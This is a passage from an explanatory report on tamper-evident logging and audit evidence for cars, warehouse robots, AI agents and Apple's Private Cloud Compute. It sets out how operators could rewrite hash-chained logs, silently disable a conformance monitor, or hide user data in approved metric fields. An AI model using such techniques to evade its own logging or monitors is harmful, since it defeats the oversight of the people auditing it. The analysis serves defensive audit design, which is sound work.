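The main difference is that a customer sees the sale and can compare what she ate and paid with her receipt. A worker may notice a robot passing too close, but she can't see that its software classified her as a stack of boxes, and in an empty aisle nobody sees the robot at all. The robot's auditor has to set up another source of evidence, such as the doors that collect receipts in Koisser and Sadeghi's design.

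An inspector can also stage something like a test purchase. She could roll a dummy into the robot's path at a known time, measure the distance with her own equipment and then ask for the log entry. This would test the robot's sensors and logging program together, but only in situations she thought to stage. When an AI agent makes a payment, the recipient could keep a receipt, but when it reads a warning and ignores it, there is no recipient to keep a record.

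## Crash and automation recorders in cars

Almost every new car in the United States and the European Union has an event data recorder (EDR), which saves a few seconds of measurements around a crash, such as speed and braking. Regulators specify each field it records. Cars that can drive themselves on motorways also need a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), which records when the automated system was activated, was deactivated or prompted the driver to take over. Both recorders store only metrics, and neither has to sign its entries, as cash registers in Germany must.

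US law does not require carmakers to fit an event data recorder (EDR) and regulates only what it records if they do. *Event Data Recorders* (2024), a rule from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, estimates that 99.5% of light vehicles from the 2021 model year had a compliant EDR. The EU has required EDRs in new types of car since July 2022 and in all new cars since July 2024.

### Five seconds of numbers

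An EDR constantly overwrites a small buffer in temporary memory and copies it to permanent memory only when something triggers it. The EU's requirements rest on UNECE's *UN Regulation No 160* (2021), an international rule from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe. It sets these triggers:

- a change in speed of more than 8 km/h, lengthways or sideways, within 150 milliseconds;
- the firing of an airbag or another restraint that works only once;
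- the activation of a device that protects pedestrians in a collision, such as a bonnet that pops up.

A car without such a bonnet may record nothing when it hits a pedestrian, because the impact barely slows it. A 1,800 kg car that strikes a 75 kg person at 50 km/h slows by only about 2 km/h. American insurers' research institutes asked NHTSA to make automatic emergency braking trigger a recording too, but NHTSA considered this outside the scope of its rule.

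After a trigger, a car under the UN regulation saves the following:

| Data | Period | Samples per second |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, accelerator, brake pedal, steering angle, engine speed | 5 seconds before the crash | 2 |
| Acceleration and rate of turning | 5 seconds before | 2 |
| Status of anti-lock brakes, stability control, emergency braking, cruise control, lane departure warning and automated steering | 5 seconds before | 2 |
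| Change in velocity during the impact | Up to 250 milliseconds after it begins | 100 |
| Seat belts and warning lamps | About 1 second before | One value |
| Firing times of airbags and belt tensioners | During the crash | One value each |
| Automatic emergency call, and whether the recorder saved the whole file | During or after the crash | One value each |

Some fields apply only if the car has the relevant sensor or system. The memory must hold at least three events. When an airbag fires, the recorder locks that event so later events can't overwrite it. The recorder may replace unlocked events, normally the oldest first.

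These requirements come from the regulation's 01 series of amendments. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 160*, a list of working documents, shows that a 02 series existed by April 2025. UN experts have also been drafting a 03 series with clearer triggers and new definitions for driver-assistance systems.

The American rule, Part 563, requires only 15 fields. Three of them (speed, accelerator and brake pedal) are sampled repeatedly as the car approaches the crash. Four optional series, including steering, must follow the same timing if the car records them. No field in Part 563 shows whether adaptive cruise control or automated steering was on, although some manufacturers record this voluntarily. Many commenters on NHTSA's 2022 proposal asked the agency to require fields for this. In the 2024 rule, NHTSA agreed that these fields might help investigators but said that Congress had asked it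 only to settle how long the recorder should run.

Part 563 has so far required five seconds of pre-crash data at two samples a second, as the UN regulation does. Researchers at Virginia Tech, working for NHTSA, found that a five-second recording missed the start of the driver's steering in 80% of rear-end crashes, 64% of intersection crashes and 88% of crashes in which the car left the road. A recorder would need between 16 and 19 seconds to capture the whole approach and crossing at an intersection in 90% of cases. NHTSA therefore chose 20 seconds, at ten samples a second.

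The higher rate matters for short actions. At two samples a second, a recorder has a 40% chance of missing a 0.3-second tap on the brake, because the whole tap can fall between two samples. Ten samples a second is fast enough to record every tap of that length.

Each series grows from 11 samples to 201, but the file stays small. NHTSA puts a typical record of one crash at 929 bytes and says the extra samples add 1,330 bytes across all seven series. The warehouse robot's cameras and scanners would produce a gigabyte in the same 20 seconds, more than 400,000 times as much.

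Carmakers still objected. General Motors records 46 data series before a crash and calculated that its files would grow from about 720 bytes to 8,260 if it sampled them all at the new rate. The recorder also has to finish writing after the crash cuts off the battery, so more data may require a larger power reserve. NHTSA estimated the cost at $0.87 to $2.20 per vehicle, while a carmakers' association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, estimated $5.40.

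NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) postponed the requirement for a fuller record. Large manufacturers must meet it in a quarter of their EDR-equipped cars from September 2028 and in all of them from September 2031. One reason for the delay was that EDRs are optional in the United States, so some manufacturers might have switched theirs off to avoid redesigning them, leaving investigators with no record from those cars.

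### No date, no place and no pictures

The UN regulation excludes the vehicle's identification number and location, information about the driver, and the date and time of the crash. It also excludes audio and video from its definition of event data. It doesn't explain these exclusions, but it leaves national privacy laws in force.

For each crash, the EDR stores the number of times the car had been switched on since the recorder was new, instead of a date. It reports the current count when an investigator downloads the data. If the count was 4,210 at the crash and is 4,213 at the download, the car has been switched on three times since the crash. The count resembles the monotonic counter in the robot's chip, but the regulation doesn't require a signature to protect it.

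When NHTSA lengthened the recording, it argued that EDRs hold no personally identifiable data and constantly overwrite what they capture unless there is a crash. The Driver Privacy Act of 2015 makes the data the property of the car's owner or lessee. Anyone else needs their consent to access it, or a court order or another legal exception, such as the one for safety research that doesn't reveal who they are.

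The engineering association SAE wanted NHTSA to show that recording the 20 seconds before a crash would clearly benefit the public. SAE noted that NHTSA had first proposed eight seconds and then cut this to five. SAE attributed the cut to concern for drivers' privacy, but NHTSA says it chose five seconds to avoid overloading the recorder's processor and losing data. The carmakers' association added that 20 seconds would capture a lot of driving behaviour unrelated to the cause of the crash.

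Leaving out the vehicle identification number protects people's privacy mainly after the file is copied into a research database. An investigator who takes the data from a wrecked car already knows whose car it is and can get the place and time of the crash from the police report.

For an automated car, the most important omission is a list of the objects that the cameras or radar detected. Under the UN regulation, the emergency braking system's status is recorded only as warning, braking, faulty, switched off or not active. This field cannot distinguish a clear road from a lorry that the software missed, because "not active" is the correct value in both cases.

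### A list of handovers

The DSSAD comes from UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157*, which covers automated lane keeping systems. These systems steer, accelerate and brake on motorway-type roads. The British Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* explains that they perform the driving task instead of the driver. The regulation has been in force since January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it.

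The DSSAD must make an entry when:

- the driver switches the system on or off, or overrides it by steering, braking or accelerating;
- the system asks the driver to take over, which the regulation calls a transition demand;
- the system starts or ends an emergency manoeuvre;
- the system begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, which brings the car to a stop if the driver doesn't respond;
- the EDR receives a trigger, or the system detects a collision;
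- the system or the car has a severe failure.

The 01 series of amendments, in force since January 2023, added entries for lane changes, including a flag for those the system aborts. Each entry holds a code for the event, the reason if there is one, the date, and the time to the nearest second. An investigator must also be able to tell which version of the software was running. The recorder writes only when an event occurs, so it has no sampling rate.

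The manufacturer documents how many entries the memory can hold. When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest. A note in the regulation suggests room for 2,500 entries, or about six months of use.

Unlike the EDR, which records speeds without dates, the DSSAD records dates and times but no speeds. Neither stores images or a list of detected objects. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working party on automated vehicles agreed in 2022 that the DSSAD's main purposes are to monitor safety and identify when the automated system was in control. Courts may use the data to decide liability, but the working party did not design the requirements for that.

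Regulation 157 covers only lane keeping systems. The UN has also been preparing rules for automated driving systems in general, which could cover robotaxis. In May 2026, NHTSA wrote that a global technical regulation on these systems was still in development and might include requirements for a DSSAD. If the United States votes for the regulation, NHTSA has to start its own process to consider adopting it. In the meantime, no federal rule requires American cars to have a DSSAD.

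### Locked memory without signatures

Regulation 160 requires that nobody can deactivate the EDR, that the data survive a power failure and a standard crash test, and that the recorder lock the data from the most serious events so that a later crash can't overwrite them. It doesn't mention hashes, signatures or secure chips, and it doesn't require the lock to stop a person who has the right tool and access to the memory from overwriting the data.

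The EU's additional rules, published on EUR-Lex, aim to have manufacturers protect EDR data against manipulation and make the data available through a standard interface. Regulation 157 requires the DSSAD to be adequately protected against manipulation such as erasure. A manufacturer could use a secure element for this, but neither UN regulation requires one.

A group from the engineering body IEEE warned NHTSA that anyone who reached a car's diagnostic port after a crash might delete or copy the data. It recommended IEEE 1616.1, a standard that locks the data with digital keys but keeps it accessible to the owner and others with a legal right to it. NHTSA declined because the request was outside the scope of its proposal and would need a separate rulemaking.

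Encryption and access control would hinder a thief or a dishonest owner. They would do less against the manufacturer, which writes the recorder's software and may be the defendant if the car's automation caused the crash. The car would need a key that the manufacturer couldn't use, or an outside witness that received a hash of the record soon after the crash, to guard against it.

### One crash in both recorders

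Suppose a car with automated lane keeping is travelling at 108 km/h, or 30 metres a second, and hits a van that has broken down in its lane. The EDR has these values, among others:

| Time before impact | Speed | Brake pedal | Accelerator | Acceleration | Emergency braking system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 s | 108 km/h | Off | 0% | 0 g | Not active |
| 1.0 s | 108 km/h | Off | 0% | 0 g | Not active |
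| 0.5 s | 94 km/h | Off | 0% | −0.8 g | Not active |
| 0 s | 80 km/h | Off | 0% | −0.8 g | Not active |

The car slowed sharply although nobody pressed the brake pedal. An investigator with only this file might suspect the automated system, but none of the steering categories in the 01 series is automated lane keeping. The DSSAD supplies the missing information:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 17:38:10 | System activated |
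| 17:42:31 | Emergency manoeuvre started |
| 17:42:32 | EDR triggered |
| 17:42:32 | Collision detected |

The entry for the EDR trigger links the two files, since the EDR does not record clock time. Together they show that the system was driving, had not asked the driver to take over, and began to brake about a second before the impact. The van was then about 26 metres away, and the car needed 57 metres to stop at 0.8 g, so the system braked too late.

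The files don't show why. A lorry in front might have hidden the van until it swerved into the next lane. The software might have dismissed the van as a roadside sign after the radar detected it from 150 metres away. Or the sensors might have missed the van until the last second. All three histories can produce the same entries, so an investigator needs the video, the radar data or the software's list of objects to tell them apart. The new American recording time would add 15 seconds of speed and pedal positions, which might show whether the car had been following slower traffic but not what it had detected.

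### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S driven by George McGee went through a T-intersection in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing next to the Tahoe. The crash killed her and seriously injured him. McGee was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which steers and controls the speed but requires the driver to supervise it. Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) reports that a federal jury found Tesla 33% liable in August 2025. The verdict required Tesla to pay about $243 million, including punitive damages.

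The trial was partly about a "collision snapshot", a single file containing video, EDR data and messages from the car's internal network. Electrek (2025), a news site that strongly criticised Tesla's conduct, reconstructed the file's history from the trial transcript. The car created the snapshot within about three minutes of the crash. It uploaded the file to Tesla's server and deleted its own copy. Police tried repeatedly to obtain the data, but for years neither they nor the plaintiffs got the snapshot from Tesla.

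The plaintiffs then had the data recovered from the car's Autopilot computer. Electrek credits Alan Moore, an accident reconstruction engineer hired by the plaintiffs. Local 10's *Tesla verdict rocked by hacker-recovered data in fatal autopilot crash case* (2025) reports that an anonymous hacker also helped. Traces left in the computer showed that the snapshot had existed and that Tesla had received it.

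The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding or losing key evidence. Tesla replied that it had made a mistake and had honestly not thought the data were there, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*. The verdict alone doesn't settle whether Tesla deliberately hid the data, because the jury was also deciding whether Autopilot was defective.

The plaintiffs said the recovered data showed that Autopilot was steering and gave McGee no warning to take over. The car's map data also marked the area as one where automatic steering should be restricted. Tesla blamed McGee, who was looking for a dropped phone and had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control.

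Investigators could check part of Tesla's account against the Part 563 fields, which include speed, the accelerator and the brake. Those fields would not resolve the plaintiffs' main complaints, which Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) identifies as Tesla's failure to restrict Autopilot to the roads it was designed for and its inadequate systems for keeping drivers attentive. Judging the first complaint depends on the car's location and map, and judging the second depends on a record of how the car monitored the driver, but Part 563 does not require cars to record any of this. Even in Europe, Regulation 157 would not have required a DSSAD, because Autopilot leaves the driver responsible for driving.

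Tesla said the $243 million verdict was wrong. At the end of August 2025, its lawyers asked the judge to throw it out, arguing that mentions of Elon Musk had misled the jury (Condon, 2025, *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*).

The dispute over the snapshot was more about who had the file than whether it was forged. A signature would have shown that the file was unaltered, but only to someone who had it. The plaintiffs could recover it only because the Autopilot computer still existed years after the crash, and many wrecked cars don't last that long. Mike Nelson, a lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal, advises Tesla owners to have their insurer keep the car until someone has established what happened.

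A receipt would offer more protection. When the car uploaded the snapshot, it could have sent the file's hash, size and time to a regulator and shown them to the owner. The police would then have known within minutes that Tesla held a recording of the crash, and could have checked any file the company later produced against the hash. The receipt would have contained no video and no personal details beyond the car's identity.

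## Robots that work without a network: PALA-1 and independent conformance monitors

The Tesla in Key Largo had a network connection, so it could upload its collision snapshot within minutes. A robot in a mine, or in a factory that forbids outside connections, may not have one, so nobody outside can receive its hashes while it works. Even so, European law will soon require many robots to keep safety records, and a manufacturer may lose in court for withholding evidence.

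### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) covers industrial robots along with other machines. It has three recording duties:

| What the machine must record | Which machines | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions, and versions of safety software uploaded after the machine went on sale or into use | All | Five years after the upload |
| Data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems | Machines with fully or partly "self-evolving" behaviour and varying levels of autonomy | One year after collection |
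| Evidence of any intervention in the installed software or its configuration | All | Not specified |

The machine must also be able to identify its safety software at any time. If the warehouse robot kept these records properly, an auditor could find out which version was running at 14:02:09.

The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly. The original text gave 14 January, which some sources still use, but a correction listed by the machinery-safety firm IBF Solutions changed the date.

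These rules cover the machine's design, so they bind the manufacturer, even though the robot and its disk are in the operator's warehouse. They call for "adequate" protection of safety-critical software and data but don't mention hashes or signatures. A manufacturer could also argue that a robot whose detection software stopped learning before it left the factory isn't self-evolving and doesn't need the one-year record.

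In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) removed machinery from the products to which the AI Act's high-risk rules apply directly. The European Commission must now add equivalent rules to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These rules must reflect the AI Act's duty to keep automatically generated logs.

Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* criticises the gap until then. It gives the hypothetical example of a forklift whose automatic brake fails to recognise a person, with no record to show whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. If the forklift's software counted as self-evolving, the one-year record would apply from January 2027. But the Machinery Regulation provides for that record only to let the manufacturer prove conformity to a national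 authority, so it would give the driver no right to see the data.

### When the manufacturer has no log to show

Suppose the robot had hit the worker and broken her ankle, and she sued the manufacturer. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), covers products that go on the market after 8 December 2026. Member states have until 9 December that year to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

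The worker must normally prove that the robot was defective and that the defect injured her. But once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the manufacturer must disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal", within limits that protect trade secrets. If it does not, the court presumes that the robot was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

This presumption works against a manufacturer that has a log and withholds it. It is less help if the robot never wrote a log or only the operator has it, because the manufacturer then has nothing to disclose. The worker could try two other routes:

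- She could show that the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of injury she suffered. A missing log may breach the Machinery Regulation, but the manufacturer could reply that a logging rule doesn't itself prevent injuries.
- She could show that technical complexity makes her case excessively difficult to prove and that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The court must then presume whichever of the two she can't prove.

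The manufacturer can rebut both presumptions too, and a trustworthy log may be its best means of doing so.

The worker has three years to sue after she learns of the injury, the defect and who is liable, but the Machinery Regulation requires the decision data to be kept for only one year. If she sues in the second year, the manufacturer may have already deleted the data without breaking that rule. The manufacturer might also argue that the data are kept only for national authorities, and a court would have to decide whether that excuses it from showing them to her.

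If a record disappeared from a numbered log, the gap would still show her that the record had existed. The plaintiffs in the Tesla case needed traces from the car's computer to prove that the snapshot had existed.

### PALA-1's records

PALA-1 is a log format for robots and for software that runs AI models. Sparysh and Verteletskyi (2026) published it as an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The draft is not a standard, and it expires on 7 March 2027.

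The format is for machines that have little processing power or battery to spare for logging and cannot reach an outside witness, either because of site rules or because they work out of range. Their logs may also be checked by someone who has no right to read the contents.

Each record has a header of 156 bytes, sometimes with extra fields, and an optional body. The main header fields are:

| Field | Bytes | Purpose |
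|---|---|---|
| Record type | 2 | Distinguishes, for example, a start-up from a safety event |
| Assurance level and clock quality | 2 | State how far to trust the log and its time |
| Sequence number | 8 | Exposes gaps |
| Start-up identifier | 16 | Changes each time the robot is switched on |
| Hash of the previous header | 32 | Links the records |
| Time since start-up, and date and time | 16 | Place the event |
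| Encryption key number | 4 | Shows which key opens the body |
| Hash of the body | 32 | Fixes the content |

For r₂, the body could hold the speed of 1.6 m/s and the distance of 0.4 m. At ten records a second, the headers alone take up 135 MB a day, or 49 GB over the year for which the Machinery Regulation requires decision data to be kept.

The logger writes one record when an action starts and another when it ends, so a crash in between leaves a start record with no end record, like an open transaction on a German cash register. If the robot is too busy to log everything, the logger drops records instead of delaying the robot. It must record how many it dropped and over what period. In the draft's sample log, one such record covers 400 entries lost in 12 seconds. Nitro-R keeps no such record of the repeats it removes.

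The robot can also combine the hashes of each second's camera frames (30 in the sample log) into a Merkle tree and log only the root. In a dispute, if the frames still exist, the operator can disclose one frame along with five hashes and keep the other 29 frames private.

A robot without a battery-backed clock may reset its date to 1 January 1970 every time it starts, and it can't correct the date without a network. PALA-1 therefore requires the robot to write a zero when the time is unknown. A checker must report any record that gives a date but marks the clock as unknown.

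### Checking a log without reading it

The hash of a record covers only its header:

hᵢ = H(headerᵢ)

Header i contains hᵢ₋₁ and the hash of body i, so the chain commits to the bodies, and a checker can verify the chain without opening them. A trade union could take a year's headers, compute one hash for each, and look for broken links and gaps in the numbering. It would not need a key or see any encrypted content.

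PALA-1 also allows erasure by destroying keys. A special record notes each deletion, and the checker reports the affected bodies as unreadable. Sparysh and Verteletskyi don't claim that this satisfies any law. They warn that the headers reveal when events happened and which components were involved.

Sparysh and Verteletskyi reject signing every record because it takes too much computation. In their project's measurements on a workstation, signing a record took 45 to 61 times as long as hashing its header, and checking a signature took 116 to 168 times as long. They expect a larger difference on small processors.

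A robot doesn't have to sign every record, since one signature on the latest hash covers all the records before it. Signatures also work when someone is allowed to check the records but not read them, because a public key can be used to verify a signature without decrypting anything. The case for leaving out signatures is therefore strongest when the hardware is very weak or records are very frequent.

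### Rebuilding the whole chain

If checking the hashes requires no key, neither does recomputing them, so the operator could change r₂ and rebuild every later header. The new log would still pass the key-free check. At ten records a second, a year's log has about 315 million headers, which would take about five minutes to rebuild at a million hashes a second.

If an intruder without the encryption keys deletes r₃ and renumbers the later records, their encrypted bodies no longer decrypt, because PALA-1's encryption ties each body to its record's number. Only an auditor with the keys would notice, and even she might not suspect tampering, because PALA-1's rules attribute a failed decryption to a wrong or destroyed key if the body still matches its hash.

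Sparysh and Verteletskyi acknowledge that the chain shows only internal consistency. They require a checker to report separately whether the log is complete, which takes a hash from outside the log, and whether it existed at a given time, which takes a witness. A checker without an outside hash must report completeness as unchecked, never as passed. They also define four levels of assurance:

| Level | Added protection | What a dishonest owner could still do |
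|---|---|---|
| A | The machine stores the latest hash separately from the log | Rebuild the log and replace the stored hash |
| B | A hardware key identifies the device | Have the same device vouch for a new log |
| B+ | A hardware counter follows the record numbers | Rebuild the log at the same length, unless the chip had also signed earlier hashes |
| C | An outside witness receives the latest hash from time to time | Rewrite only the records since the last witnessed hash |

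The draft describes level A as self-diagnosis that offers no protection against the owner. At level B+, an owner can't start a new log from zero unnoticed, because the counter never returns to zero. But the counter shows only how many records there should be, not what they contained, so the robot's chip would also have to sign hashes.

Level C protects the log best, but it depends on the witness that a robot without a network can't reach. People could carry the hashes instead. The robot could show its latest hash, 64 characters long, as a square barcode at the end of each shift, and a union representative could photograph it. PALA-1's comparison then has three possible results:

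- If the photographed hash is the latest one in the log, the log is complete up to that point.
- If it belongs to an earlier record, the log has a newer part that no photograph covers.
- If it appears nowhere, somebody has replaced the log or cut it short.

If the representative photographed the screen at 22:00, the operator would have had almost eight hours after the near miss to rewrite r₂ and r₃. A worker who photographed it right after pressing the stop button would leave him only moments.

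SealFS, which researchers have tried on two commercial robots, prevents an intruder from rebuilding past records offline. However, anyone who checks its log needs a copy of the secret keys and could use that copy to forge the log.

PALA-1's own tests mostly show that programmers can follow the specification. Four people have written new programs from the text that reproduce its published results, and three of them had no connection with the project at the time. One of them exposed an error in the checking rules by constructing hostile examples. Another pointed out that the specification treats an action without an end as evidence of a crash but did not require checkers to look for such actions. The project now reports them as advisory findings. Neither result shows how the format performs on a working robot.

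### Data that never reach the log

A second Internet-Draft is more explicit about where its evidence begins. El Khatabi (2026), in *Verifiable Telemetry Ledgers for Resource-Constrained Environments*, describes a log for small sensors that send readings to a gateway, a computer that collects them. Like PALA-1, it is not a standard, and it expires on 6 December 2026. The gateway handles the readings as follows:

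1. It checks that each message is authentic and new, then decrypts it.
2. It converts the reading into a record with a fixed format and hashes it.
3. At the end of the day, it combines the hashes into a Merkle root and writes a file that also contains the previous day's root.
4. It sends the file's hash to a public timestamping service, at once or when a connection becomes available.

The protection covers only readings that the gateway has accepted. El Khatabi states that it doesn't prove that the record is complete, that the measurements are true, or that a dishonest gateway hasn't dropped some readings beforehand.

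Sensors number their messages, so an auditor might see that message 42 is missing. But a message lost on the radio link leaves the same gap as one the gateway deliberately discarded. El Khatabi recommends that gateways keep a list of the messages they reject and why. But the rules exclude this list from the hashed record, so a dishonest gateway could change it later.

The two drafts also differ in how much an auditor has to see. A PALA-1 checker needs only the headers to follow the links between all the records. El Khatabi's format has three classes of disclosure. In the fullest, the operator publishes every record, so anyone can recompute the day's root. In the middle class, the operator withholds some records. In the most limited, the auditor can confirm little more than that the day's file existed when it was timestamped.

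The two designs build their Merkle trees differently. If a level of the tree has an odd number of hashes, El Khatabi's gateway repeats the last one, so a list of three records can have the same root as a list of four in which the last record appears twice. Sparysh and Verteletskyi forbid repeating the hash because doing so has caused a known vulnerability. El Khatabi's timestamped file also lists every hash and the total count, so an auditor who has the file can tell the two lists apart.

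In the warehouse robot, the evidence begins when the logging program receives data from the detection software. Neither draft's checks would reveal a stop that the detection software did not report or a worker it misclassified as boxes.

Sparysh and Verteletskyi found a similar limit in their own software for AI models. A widely used agent program exchanged tool calls with the model as ordinary text and ran them itself. The logger recorded none of these calls because they never passed through it in a form it could recognise.

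### A monitor outside the controller

*Valid Compliance Evidence for Fleets of Autonomous Robots*, an August 2026 preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, proposes a separate component, called an Independent Conformance Monitor, to produce compliance evidence. No published safety standard for a specific type of machine yet covers industrial mobile robots that have to balance, which include many humanoids. The preprint argues that European law nevertheless attaches a defined consequence to missing evidence. The Product Liability Directive only partly supports this claim, because the consequence is a presumption that the manufacturer can rebut.

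The proposal consists of eleven requirements. Each follows from a law or a physical limit and comes with a test that an outside party can run. The preprint also derives three constraints mathematically, but it includes no experiments to show that such a monitor works.

The first constraint is that the monitor responds too slowly to be part of any control loop that has to react quickly. In the warehouse, the robot's own safety system would still have to brake for the worker while the monitor observed, so a slow or faulty monitor couldn't delay an emergency stop.

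Calibration sets the second limit, because averaging can't remove a constant error. If a sensor has a constant error b and random noise σ, the average of n readings has a typical error of about

√(b² + σ²/n)

Suppose a speed sensor reads 0.05 m/s too low and has random noise of 0.1 m/s. Averaging 100 readings reduces the noise to 0.01 m/s, but the constant error remains. The monitor would report a robot travelling at 1.03 m/s as going about 0.98 m/s, below a limit of 1 m/s, and taking more readings would not correct this.

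The third problem arises when the monitor learns what is normal while the robot is still starting up. Suppose it raises an alarm when vibration exceeds three times the level measured at start-up. If normal vibration is 1 unit but start-up produces 5, the threshold becomes 15, and a fault that causes 8 units goes unreported. The preprint warns that such a check can be disabled silently and leave a record that looks compliant. Signing that record would not help, but logging the reference value and the threshold would let an auditor see that 15 was far too high.

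### What a second sensor would add

In the warehouse, the monitor could be a ceiling-mounted laser scanner that measures the distance between the robot and every person nearby. It should have its own clock, key and log, and someone other than the operator should run it. It could keep a metrics-only record, so nobody would have to store video of the workers.

If the robot's log showed 3.1 m at 14:02:09 and the scanner's showed 0.4 m, the auditor would know that one of them was wrong and could investigate. Comparing the two logs over a month would also expose omissions. If the scanner counted 40 near misses and the robot's log contained 25, the operator would have to explain the other 15.

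The scanner's data could also show which of the two histories produced the original three records. If the scanner tracked the second worker in the open aisle for several seconds before 14:02:09, she was probably in the robot's view and the robot's software failed to recognise her. If she came from behind a rack at the last moment, the auditor would look at the operator's choice of route and speed.

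The benefit depends on the two systems failing for different reasons. Suppose the robot misses one person in 1,000 and the scanner misses one in 100. If their failures are unrelated, both miss about one person in 100,000. But if one in ten of the robot's misses has a cause that also blinds the scanner, such as dust in the air, both miss about one person in 9,000. Using the same sensor and detection software in both would make shared failures even more likely.

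The auditor must also allow for errors in both measurements. If each distance can be wrong by 10 cm, measurement error alone can explain a disagreement of 20 cm. A half-second difference between the clocks shifts the apparent position of a robot moving at 1.6 m/s by 80 cm. Both logs could include an event with a precise time, such as the robot breaking a light beam at a door, so that the auditor can align them.

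A robot in a mine or a field can't rely on a ceiling-mounted scanner, so the monitor would have to be mounted on the robot in a sealed box with its own battery. An accelerometer in the box could confirm that the robot stopped suddenly at 14:02:10 without any data from the controller. Measuring how close the worker was would require a second distance sensor with a clear view. The operator could cover that sensor or unplug the box, so the monitor should write a record every second, including a check that the sensor's view is clear.

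## Apple's Private Cloud Compute: a server that exports only approved logs and metrics

The servers of Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) are always online, but Apple designed them to release almost nothing about the data they process. PCC handles requests from Apple Intelligence, the AI features on iPhones, iPads and Macs, that need a larger model than the device can run. Apple built it to protect users, including from Apple's own staff, rather than to audit autonomous agents. It is still the strongest widely used example of withholding content, because Apple gave up tools that cloud operators normally depend on.

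Apple's 2024 announcement, *Private Cloud Compute*, describes the accidents the company wanted to prevent. An engineer fixing a fault might cause a load balancer, which distributes incoming traffic, to record thousands of complete user requests. A new version of the service might add a routine log that captures personal data, and no outside researcher could detect it.

### One email summary, step by step

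Suppose a patient asks her phone to summarise an email from a hospital about her operation. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, took apart the software on Apple devices and found that proofreading runs on the device, while a summary requested in the Mail app goes to PCC. The request takes this route:

1. The phone obtains single-use credentials that show it may use PCC without identifying its owner. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address from Apple.
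2. The phone checks the attestations of several servers against a public, append-only log of software releases. It rejects any server whose software isn't listed.
3. It encrypts the email so that only the servers it has accepted can decrypt it. The load balancer passes on data it can't read.
4. A server decrypts the email, runs the model and returns the summary.
5. The server deletes the email and the summary. Its security chip also replaces the disk's encryption keys at every restart, which makes anything left on the disk unreadable.

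Dittmar and colleagues point out that no cryptographic protocol can force a server to delete a request, so the deletion in step 5 depends on the server's software. The phone therefore has to check that software before sending anything.

### A filter on everything that leaves the server

Apple's engineers can't log in to a running PCC server, and the server has no general-purpose logging. Only structured logs and metrics that Apple has specified in advance and audited may leave it. If an engineer debugging a problem added code to log the first 100 characters of every email, an ordinary server would send that text to the company's log collection, but a PCC server should keep it unless Apple has approved that type of entry.

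A program called splunkloggingd enforces this. In October 2024, Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* announced the release of source code for splunkloggingd and several other components.

Free text is easy to overlook in such a design. Google warns that the developer preview of Encrypted Zone, its isolated environment for running code, does not yet control what programs print as ordinary output and error messages. For the production version, Google plans to disable this output or ensure that reading it triggers a visible "break glass" event.

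Apple both runs the PCC servers and approves new fields for their logs and metrics. It refers to "multiple independent layers of review" but doesn't name the reviewers or say whether any work outside the company. For crash recorders in cars, regulators choose the fields.

A program can hide user content in an approved field by writing false values. A response time stored as a 32-bit number takes up four bytes, so 50 false response times could hold 200 characters of an email. Rounding the times to 10 milliseconds and capping them at 10 seconds would limit each entry to about 1,000 possible values, and the same text would need about 160 entries. A reviewer therefore has to examine the program that computes a field as well as the field's name and format.

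A researcher with a suitable Mac can do some of this herself. She can list the releases in the public log, verify that the log is consistent and download the software for each release. Apple's virtual research environment runs a release on her Mac with only minor changes to the software. She could send it a request containing an invented phrase, then search for that phrase in everything that passes the filter. Apple offers up to $50,000 for finding an accidental disclosure of data, and up to $250,000 for a remote attack that exposes request data outside the protected system.

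Her test would show what the filter lets through on a Mac, but not what Apple's servers have sent. She also can't rely on the published source code alone. Dittmar and colleagues report that nobody outside Apple can compile it into exactly the software Apple ships. They also found that the published source includes a check on users' credentials that was not active in the live service. Apple clarified its documentation in response to their reports but did not change the checks. The inactive check was unrelated to the log filter, but it is a good reason to test the running software.

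Apple may also wait up to 90 days after logging a release's hash before publishing the software. During that time, phones may trust a program that no outsider has been able to inspect. The logged hash prevents Apple from substituting a cleaner program later, but the original may already have caused harm.

### The release log and the exported metrics

The public log and the exported metrics are separate records, and only the public log is append-only by Apple's description.

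| | Public release log | Exported logs and metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Written by | Apple, when it approves a release | The servers, as they work |
| Contents | Hashes of the software that may run | Approved measurements and events that describe how it ran |
| Readers | Anyone | Apple's operations staff |
| Main protection | Nobody can remove a release unnoticed | The filter keeps user data out |

The patient's request adds nothing to the release log, which would be the same whether the servers had handled ten million requests or none. The request may add a response time or an error code to the metrics. If Apple deleted a week of metrics, the release log would still verify.

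### From a signed number to a credible one

The release log can still make metrics more trustworthy. Suppose Apple reported that a safety filter on its servers had blocked 31 of 10,000 requests. A signature alone would not rule out a program that always reports 31. An auditor would have better evidence if four things were true:

1. The server's security chip held a signing key that only one software release could use.
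2. The attestation named that release together with the matching public key.
3. The server signed the number with that key.
4. The auditor found the release in the public log and examined the code that counts blocked requests.
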